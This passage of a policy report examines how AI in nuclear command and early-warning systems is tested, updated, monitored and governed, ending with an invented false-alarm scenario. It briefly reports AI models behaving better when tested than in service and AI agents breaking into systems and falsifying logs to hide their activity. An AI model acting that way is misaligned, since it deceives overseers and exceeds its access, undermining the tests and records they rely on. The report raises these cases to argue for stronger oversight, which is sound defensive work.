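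The Pentagon's manual on AI testing suits trained models better because it focuses on how they perform with unfamiliar data, under attack and when people use them. It applies to AI across the department but lets each programme set its own pass marks. The version issued in December 2024 excludes generative AI, including LLMs, until test procedures mature. The department's web page *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems* describes the necessary methods and tools as still emerging.

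A command could combine the Air Force's independent testers with the Pentagon's withheld data and attack tests, but it would still have to set its own error limits for nuclear warning.

### The Federation of American Scientists' proposal

A policy memo from the Federation of American Scientists proposes a joint framework for assessing AI in NC3 and in the care of the nuclear stockpile. STRATCOM, the Pentagon's nuclear and general policy offices, its research agency DARPA, and the agency that oversees the nuclear laboratories would write it together. STRATCOM and the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office would put it into practice. DARPA and the AI office would also join the Nuclear Weapons Council, the body that approves trade-offs in American nuclear programmes.

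The proposed framework would test how often a model invents information, how it performs with real operators, and how the model and its operators respond to attack. The next table compares the framework with existing rules.

| | Air Force software certification | Pentagon manual on AI testing | Proposed framework |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Covers | Software that handles nuclear weapon commands and targeting | AI across the department, except generative AI and some other advanced types | AI in NC3 and stockpile work, including generative AI |
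| Main tests | Code inspection, safety tests, search for sabotage | Withheld data, attacks, performance with users | Invented information, performance with users, attacks |
| Who is responsible | A body independent of the developer | Operational test organisations | STRATCOM and the Pentagon's AI office |

The memo's main addition is a test of how often generative AI invents information. It calls for using data relevant to the model's intended use, which could be highly sensitive, because public benchmarks may not reflect how the model will perform on that data. Testers could check every statement in an LLM's summaries of intelligence reports against the originals. If they found no inventions in 3,000 independent statements, the rate would probably be below 1 in 1,000, though a longer briefing would still be more likely to contain one. Some language models can also detect when they are being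 tested, as Anthropic reported of Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, so they may behave worse in service than in tests.

The proposal is weaker on independence. STRATCOM knows best how crews would use a system, but its commander has also spoken in favour of adopting AI, and the memo doesn't require a separate body to check the results. A separate team with the power to stop a project would address this problem. The memo also sets no pass marks, which written error limits for each task would provide.

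The memo is a recommendation, and it does not report any government decision to adopt it. According to the Federation's June 2025 workshop report, there was no known agreed American guidance or measures for judging proposed uses of AI in NC3. Workshop participants also considered early warning a lower-stakes use, at least where fixed-rule software combines streams of data. That label, like Saltini's "moderate" rating for analysing sensor data, could lead an assessor to test such software too little.

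### Why an update reopens the evidence

Test results apply to a particular version of the software in a particular system. When programmers change one rule in conventional software, they can trace which other parts depend on it and concentrate their tests there. Retraining can change every parameter in a neural network, so there may be no part that testers can safely skip.

An update can introduce errors even when overall accuracy improves. Suppose a classifier makes 40 errors on 100,000 recorded events and the retrained version makes 30. If the new version corrected 22 of the old errors, 18 remain and the other 12 are new. Those 12 might all involve one missile type that crews had learned to trust the software to recognise. Testers should compare the two versions' results on each event as well as their total errors.

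If an updated system gives the same answers as the old version on every recorded event, earlier test results for ordinary conditions probably still apply. They are weaker evidence about rare events, and almost no evidence about deliberate deception, because an attacker may be able to find new inputs that fool the new version. Crews may also respond differently if the confidence scores or the timing of alerts have changed.

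Even if the model stays the same, a new sensor, another source of data, a lower alarm threshold or, for an LLM, a new prompt can make old test results invalid. The Air Force's rules call for critical software to be verified again when a programme moves it to a different processor or rebuilds it with different tools. The Pentagon's manual requires testers to evaluate changes caused by new versions of a model or by model drift, a gradual change in performance during use. It also warns that training the same model twice on the same data can produce different results, so testers can't treat a newly trained copy as the version they approved.

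Frequent updates can make a full test impossible. If parallel running takes a year and developers retrain the model every three months, no version will complete its tests. The command has to keep one version fixed long enough to test and use it, and save improvements for the next one.

Security repairs can't always wait that long. The Air Force's rules suggest a solution by separating nuclear-critical software from the rest of the system. Critical software can send status information out but can't accept data from programs that developers update continuously, so those programs can change without a new nuclear certification each time. Developers must still run automatic tests of the connections at every release, and safety officials can demand more verification once many small changes have accumulated. A warning classifier is harder to isolate because officers need its output. But a command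 could keep the model fixed while engineers repair the network software around it, provided they check after each repair that the model still receives the same data and produces the same output.

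## Protective measures once a system is in use

A warning model can become less reliable even if nobody changes it. Sensors age, rivals build new missiles, and the crews who took part in the trials move to other jobs. Testers will also have missed some faults. A nuclear command therefore needs measures that limit the damage from errors while the system is in use. Little is publicly known about which measures any nuclear command uses, so the case for most measures inside a warning system rests on how such software fails and on past false alarms.

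### Measures inside the warning system

| Measure | Failure it catches | Failure it misses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A confirming channel with no AI | The model reports missiles that don't exist | Both sensors correctly detect a harmless rocket, or the weapon is one the second sensor can't detect |
| A simpler fallback | The model crashes, or the crew has switched it off | The model is wrong and nobody has noticed |
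| Monitoring for changed inputs | A sensor fault or a new kind of weather makes many inputs unusual | One deceptive input looks ordinary |
| Logs | Small errors form a pattern over weeks or months | An error is happening now |
| A switch-off rule | The crew keeps using a model that has shown a fault | The fault has no symptoms |

A confirming channel has to stay free of AI all the way from the sensor to the officer. A contractor might replace a radar's noise filter with a trained model during a routine upgrade, and the crew at the warning centre might not realise they had lost their independent check. One named officer should therefore have to approve every software change in the channel. Pressure to combine data from every source is likely to grow. Agahi reports that the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit has announced plans for technology that would combine satellite, radar and other intelligence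 data and find connections that analysts might miss. Such a tool could be useful, but only if at least one sensor keeps a separate path to the crew.

The natural fallback is the rule-based program that the command used before the model. Participants in a February 2026 roundtable held by the Federation of American Scientists wanted redundant systems wherever AI might increase nuclear risk. But a fallback gets worse if nobody uses it, because its rules go out of date and crews forget how to interpret its output. If the old program raises ten false alarms a year and the model raises one, switching to the old program for a two-week crisis increases the chance of at least one false alarm in that time from about 4% to 32%. Officers need to know about this higher risk in advance, and they need regular shifts with the model's output hidden.

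Monitoring software compares current inputs with those the model normally receives. In the earlier example, a classifier abstained on 2,000 events a year, or five or six a day. If abstentions occurred at random, a day with 15 or more would come only about once in five years, so a count that high would be a good reason to call an engineer. In practice, unusual weather would trigger the monitor more often than that. The monitor would also miss a gradual change if engineers kept updating its baseline. As with abstentions, a warning from the monitor must never lower an alert.

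Logs should record the raw input, the model version, its output, and what the crew saw and did. NORAD could never reproduce the exact failure behind its 1979 false alarm, and a better record might have helped. For an LLM, the log should include every answer, since an official may have asked several times and kept only the answer they preferred. Investigators of conventional strikes need similar records. Agahi cites the February 2026 strike on an elementary school in Minab, Iran, which killed more than 150 people, as an example of the danger of relying on AI-generated assessments without properly checking the intelligence. A log showing what the software recommended and which reports analysts opened would help establish how much the software contributed to a mistake like this.

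The software must not be able to edit its own log. According to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. A military command can prevent this by sending the log over a one-way link to storage that nobody can overwrite.

Shanahan wants commands to prepare for rapid human intervention as soon as people detect unexpected behaviour. Officers may hesitate to switch off an expensive system in a crisis, so the command should write the rule beforehand. A reasonable version would have four parts:

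- The duty commander can remove the model's output from the displays without asking anyone.
- The commander must do so if the model reports objects that are absent from the raw data, or misses a launch that the old system detected.
- Switching the model off does not cancel any alert it has already raised.
- Only engineers outside the crew can approve switching it back on, after they have found the cause.

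An adversary might provoke a few harmless false alarms to get the model switched off before an attack, so the shutdown rule is safe only if the fallback can detect an attack without the model. The off switch should also cut off the software's data and connections rather than just instruct it to stop. Shanahan warns that enforcing what advanced AI agents must not do will be far harder than directing them to a task.

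### Fail-safe reviews

A fail-safe review is a periodic, independent study of how nuclear weapons could be used by accident, by mistake or without authority. It is independent because the people who run a warning system may be too used to its weaknesses to notice them. For its reviews, the US government charters a committee of outside experts, which examines the systems and reports its findings, mostly in secret.

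Little information about these reviews is public. According to NTI's *Summary of the 1992 Final Report of the Federal Advisory Committee* (2026), the government has released only a redacted version of the first one. The committee examined whether the command system could meet the "always/never" requirement by preventing unauthorised use and carrying out authorised orders reliably and on time. It also looked for weaknesses in the system and ways to improve it.

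Former senator Sam Nunn, NTI's co-chair, proposed new reviews in March 2020, according to APLN's *Global Nuclear Fail-Safe*. Congress ordered one in the defence authorisation act for 2022. NTI's *U.S. Nuclear Policies for a Safer World* reports that the review ended in 2024 and that Congress received a briefing. The review covered NC3 and the systems for warning and attack assessment, and NTI says its aims included protecting against the mistaken use of a weapon after a false warning. This aim goes further than the "always/never" requirement. The public knows little about the review beyond its scope and dates. NTI worked with Congress to get the review, so it is not a neutral judge of the review's value.

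The review finished before STRATCOM set out its AI plans in March 2025, so it can't have assessed any AI the command has adopted since. In September 2026, NTI's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* called for "AI-informed" reviews in every nuclear-armed state. The proposal would extend reviews to AI in intelligence analysis, cyber operations, targeting and decision support, as well as in command and control. Reviewers would also question three assumptions behind earlier safety reviews. The last column of the table gives possible checks for each assumption.

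| Earlier assumption | Why AI weakens it | Evidence reviewers could demand |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Systems behave largely as designed | Retraining can change a model's behaviour in ways nobody intended | Every version used since the last review, with its errors |
| Human judgment is central to decisions | Crews may accept wrong advice, and leaders may not know that AI shaped a briefing | The share of planted false alarms that crews accept, and a map from the President's briefing back to each program |
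| People can adequately test the technology | No data exists from a real nuclear attack | A written list of what the tests could not establish, and the backup for each gap |

NTI adds that AI developers generally don't understand nuclear operations, while many nuclear officials don't understand advanced AI. A review team would need both kinds of expertise and should not include people from the companies that sold the software.

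The interval between reviews matters as much as their content. The latest review ended more than 30 years after the 1992 report. Even if reviews took place every five years, a developer who retrained a model every three months would produce 20 versions between reviews. A significant change to the software or an unexplained false alarm should therefore trigger a smaller review at once. NTI points out that states can start without waiting for their rivals, because a fail-safe review requires no negotiation. But a review that doesn't involve rivals does little to reassure them, because they can't read the findings or check whether the government acted on them.

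### Giving leaders more time

Launch on warning means launching missiles after sensors report an attack but before any warheads land. This is why Blair's timeline gives the President only seven or eight minutes between the briefing and the order. If a state does not rely on launching before impact, officers can keep checking an alarm until the warheads would land, about half an hour after launch for an ICBM and less for a missile fired from a nearby submarine. If nothing explodes by then, they will know the alarm was false, even if their checks missed the error. This protects against bad data, deception and misplaced trust in software, without anyone having to know which of them caused the alarm.

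Kimball (2026), in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, urges nuclear-armed states to move away from plans for prompt retaliation. A participant in the Federation of American Scientists' roundtable said that slow decisions can calm a crisis because they leave time for diplomacy. The Federation contrasts this with the Pentagon's "AI-First" strategy, which treats military adoption of AI as a race.

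The argument against waiting is that it can weaken deterrence, which requires an adversary to believe that a first strike would not prevent retaliation. If the adversary knows that a state will wait, it can plan to destroy the state's missile silos, command posts and leaders before anyone responds. The danger depends on what would survive. Suppose one state has 400 warheads in silos and 400 on submarines that the enemy can't find. If it lost every silo, it could still retaliate with the 400 warheads on submarines. Suppose a second state has 60 mobile launchers, and an attack would destroy 54 of them. Missile defences might stop some of the missiles fired from the remaining six, so the second state has a much stronger reason to launch early.

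AI could put more states in that position by making submarines and mobile launchers easier to find. Su, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, warn that states may adopt launch on warning out of fear for their retaliatory forces. Those states would then face more pressure to act on alarms, including those that AI helped to raise.

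Waiting also requires a command system that can survive an attack. A state whose only authorised leader is killed may be unable to respond. States can reduce this risk by building better-protected command posts and arranging a clear succession. Giving commanders advance authority to launch would be quicker and cheaper, but it would make unauthorised use more likely.

A state with secure submarines has a strong case for giving up its reliance on early launch. A state unwilling to do this could keep the ability to launch before impact but forbid anyone to present that option until a sensor channel without AI has confirmed the attack. On Blair's timings for a Russian ICBM attack, this rule has little downside, because radar reports arrive between minutes 10 and 15 and the President doesn't have to choose until minute 17. The rule would be harder to follow in a submarine attack from close range,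 and a frightened leader could overrule it.

### Promises between states

Arms control treaties have limited nuclear forces by limiting things that inspectors can count, but few promises about AI can work that way. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic forces, expired in February 2026 without a successor. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) nevertheless suggests that agreements on AI in nuclear forces may be easier to reach than agreements on other nuclear or AI issues. That seems plausible, partly because governments would give up less, though such agreements are also harder to verify.

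| Promise | What the other state can check | What it can't check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Exchange information on how AI is used | Whether the reports match published budgets and doctrine | What runs on classified computers |
| Give notice of missile tests | Whether each launch it detects had a notice | The purpose of a launch |
| Report AI incidents | Incidents that affect its own networks | Incidents the other state keeps secret |
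| Answer a hotline | Whether test messages get a reply | Whether anyone will answer truthfully in a crisis |
| Not interfere with warning systems | Jamming or damage, though not always who caused it | Malicious software that is still inactive |
| Not rely on launch before impact | Separate storage of warheads, if inspectors have access | War plans and secret orders |

Exchanges about AI should probably begin with definitions. Su and colleagues report that in China "NC3" refers mainly to the software of technical command systems, while the American term also covers the infrastructure for monitoring, planning and directing forces. The two governments could therefore sign the same statement about NC3 but commit to different things. Kimball wants military officials to report regularly on how they use AI in nuclear operations and what precautions they take, with independent audits. The audits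 would be far more informative than the reports, which are a modest request, but a state would have to reveal some of its most sensitive systems, and that could help an attacker.

Advance notice of missile tests is the easiest of these promises to verify, and it directly helps warning crews. In a 1988 agreement, the United States and the Soviet Union promised to give each other at least 24 hours' notice of long-range ballistic missile launches. Each side could detect an unannounced launch by satellite. But the notice must reach the duty officers, as the Norwegian rocket incident of 1995 showed. China, which carried out a missile test in the Pacific in July 2026, is not a party to the agreement.

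Non-interference is much harder. A 1971 agreement requires the United States and Russia to notify each other immediately if they detect signs of interference with their warning systems that could create a risk of nuclear war. New START banned interference with the satellites and other technical means used to verify it, but that ban lapsed with the treaty.

More recent proposals concern AI specifically. The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* includes proposals from two participants in a long-running dialogue between American and Chinese experts. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution argues that only humans should have authority to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command system. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University proposes banning AI from attacking such systems autonomously. As described, both rules would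 still let a person order the attack, and the victim might be unable to tell whether a person or an AI had started it. A ban on all peacetime intrusions into warning systems would be clearer, though states that want to spy on those systems would resist it.

### The US–China incident channel

China and the United States have discussed an emergency channel for AI since 2023. The Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) reports that talks in Switzerland in 2024 went badly. The Chinese delegation dismissed American fears of runaway AI as almost theoretical and turned the discussion to export controls. The idea of an emergency channel came up again in May 2026, when Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed both governments with its ability to break into computer systems.

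The United States and China announced a channel for AI incidents on 25 and 26 September 2026, after President Xi's visit to Washington. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both statements. The White House promised a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents", where SI stands for President Trump's term "super intelligence". China's State Council used the term "AI incidents". The two governments also set up a dialogue on risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by or in November. Neither quoted passage mentions nuclear weapons.

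Many practical questions were still open. Paul Triolo, a China specialist quoted by VOA, said both governments would first need rules requiring companies to report serious incidents at home, then agree on a threshold for telling each other. He thought a likely trigger would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to computers in either country. Sisson told VOA that an incident affecting nuclear command should quickly reach both leaders. That is sensible, but no published rule of the channel requires it.

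On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States and China had agreed on a direct channel for serious incidents and expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that officials had not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

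Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for closer coordination on AI security risks and for keeping AI under human control, and the leaders agreed to draw up an action plan for stable strategic relations, according to 24 Chasa's Bulgarian report *Доналд Тръмп*. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reported that they expected to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami. At the end of November, there was still no public confirmation that the AI exchange had taken place or that the channel was working.

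War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) classifies the arrangement as a confidence-building measure because it is voluntary and has no means of enforcement or verification. It could still be worthwhile as one, because a government that learns within hours that a rogue AI agent caused an intrusion has less reason to treat it as preparation for war. But the notice would have to be believable, since a state that attacked deliberately could also claim that the intrusion was an AI accident.

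The channel seems much less suited to a missile alert, when officers have only minutes to act. Jiang has proposed a separate military hotline for AI incidents. Even an established line may not help if the other side doesn't answer, as in February 2023, when China declined a call from the US defence secretary after American forces shot down a Chinese balloon. Staff on both sides would have to practise using the line and have authority to reply without waiting for a political decision.

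### The Firebreaks project

The Firebreaks project is looking for more specific precautions than a promise to keep people in control. The Arms Control Association, the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab and the European Leadership Network run it, with funding from the Carnegie Corporation of New York. European Leadership Network's *Firebreaks* sets out the plan:

1. Specialists in AI policy and nuclear operations draw up a menu of measures to reduce the risks of integrating AI.
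2. The partners assess these measures for the United States, using methods such as tabletop exercises.
3. Experts on other nuclear-armed states consider whether the same measures would work there.

The plan addresses a real weakness in the debate, where earlier recommendations have been, in its organisers' words, "tentative and scattershot". Tabletop exercises can reveal that a measure takes too long or that two officers each think the other is responsible for it, but they can't show that software will obey a technical limit. Kimball, who heads the Arms Control Association, has separately proposed talks on automated "firebreaks" that would stop AI-enabled actions leading to nuclear escalation. Engineers could test a firebreak on their own systems, but another state would have to take their word that it was installed and still switched on.

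### An alert that the radar does not confirm

In this invented incident, two nuclear-armed states are in a severe crisis when a satellite detects sunlight on unusually high clouds, which the AI classifier wrongly reports as three land-based missiles. The old rule-based program runs alongside the classifier, and the radar channel contains no AI. The timings follow Blair's account.

| Minute | What happens | Measure that acts |
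| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | The classifier reports three missiles, 96% certain. An officer examines the heat images first and records "two bright spots, both flickering" | Raw data and the log |
| 2 | The old program, using the same satellite data, raises no alert | Simpler fallback |
| 3 | Software marks the cloud height as outside the range of the training data | Monitoring for changed inputs |
| 4 | The team reports medium confidence and adds that only one kind of sensor has detected anything and the programs disagree | Labelling of AI-based evidence |
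| 5 | The commander finds that one of the three "missiles" has no matching heat in the raw data and removes the classifier's output. The alert stays in force | Switch-off rule |
| 6 to 9 | Officers notify the President and find no notice of a missile test. A message to the other state explains that any visible alert is precautionary | Launch notices and hotline |
| 9 to 10 | The STRATCOM commander briefs the President and recommends waiting for the radar | Policy of not relying on launch before impact |
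| 10 to 15 | The radar detects no missiles. Its crew confirms that it is still tracking known satellites | AI-free confirmation |
| 15 | The last moment for real missiles to appear on radar passes, and the teams lower their confidence to "none" | AI-free confirmation |
| 17 | The President would have had to choose by now under a plan for prompt launch, but gives no order | Longer decision time |
| 30 | No warheads explode | Longer decision time |

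The early measures don't prove that the alarm is false. The old program uses the same satellite as the classifier, and unfamiliar clouds don't rule out missiles. The other government's reply is no better as evidence, because that government would deny an attack whether or not it had launched one. The call is meant to stop its officers from misreading American precautions and responding with their own.

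The radar provides the decisive evidence. On the crisis day in the earlier example, a single alarm had a 3.5% chance of being real. If a radar that detects 99% of such missiles finds none, that chance falls to about 1 in 2,800. If someone has jammed the radar, the chance is still 3.5%, so its crew checks that it can still detect known satellites. Finding nothing would also be very weak evidence if officers suspected stealthy cruise missiles.

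If the missiles had been real, the radar would have confirmed them by minute 15, and by Blair's timings the President would still have had two minutes to order a launch. A state that planned to wait for impact would have had longer but would have risked losing its silos.

The next morning, engineers retrieve the log and run the old and new software on the recorded data. The classifier stays off the displays until they find the cause. If they retrain it on the new clouds, the new version has to go through the tests again. Independent reviewers check whether the crew followed the rules and whether anyone hesitated to use the switch. The government also explains the false alarm to the other state, whose warning crews may have seen American bombers start their engines and recorded a false alarm of their own.
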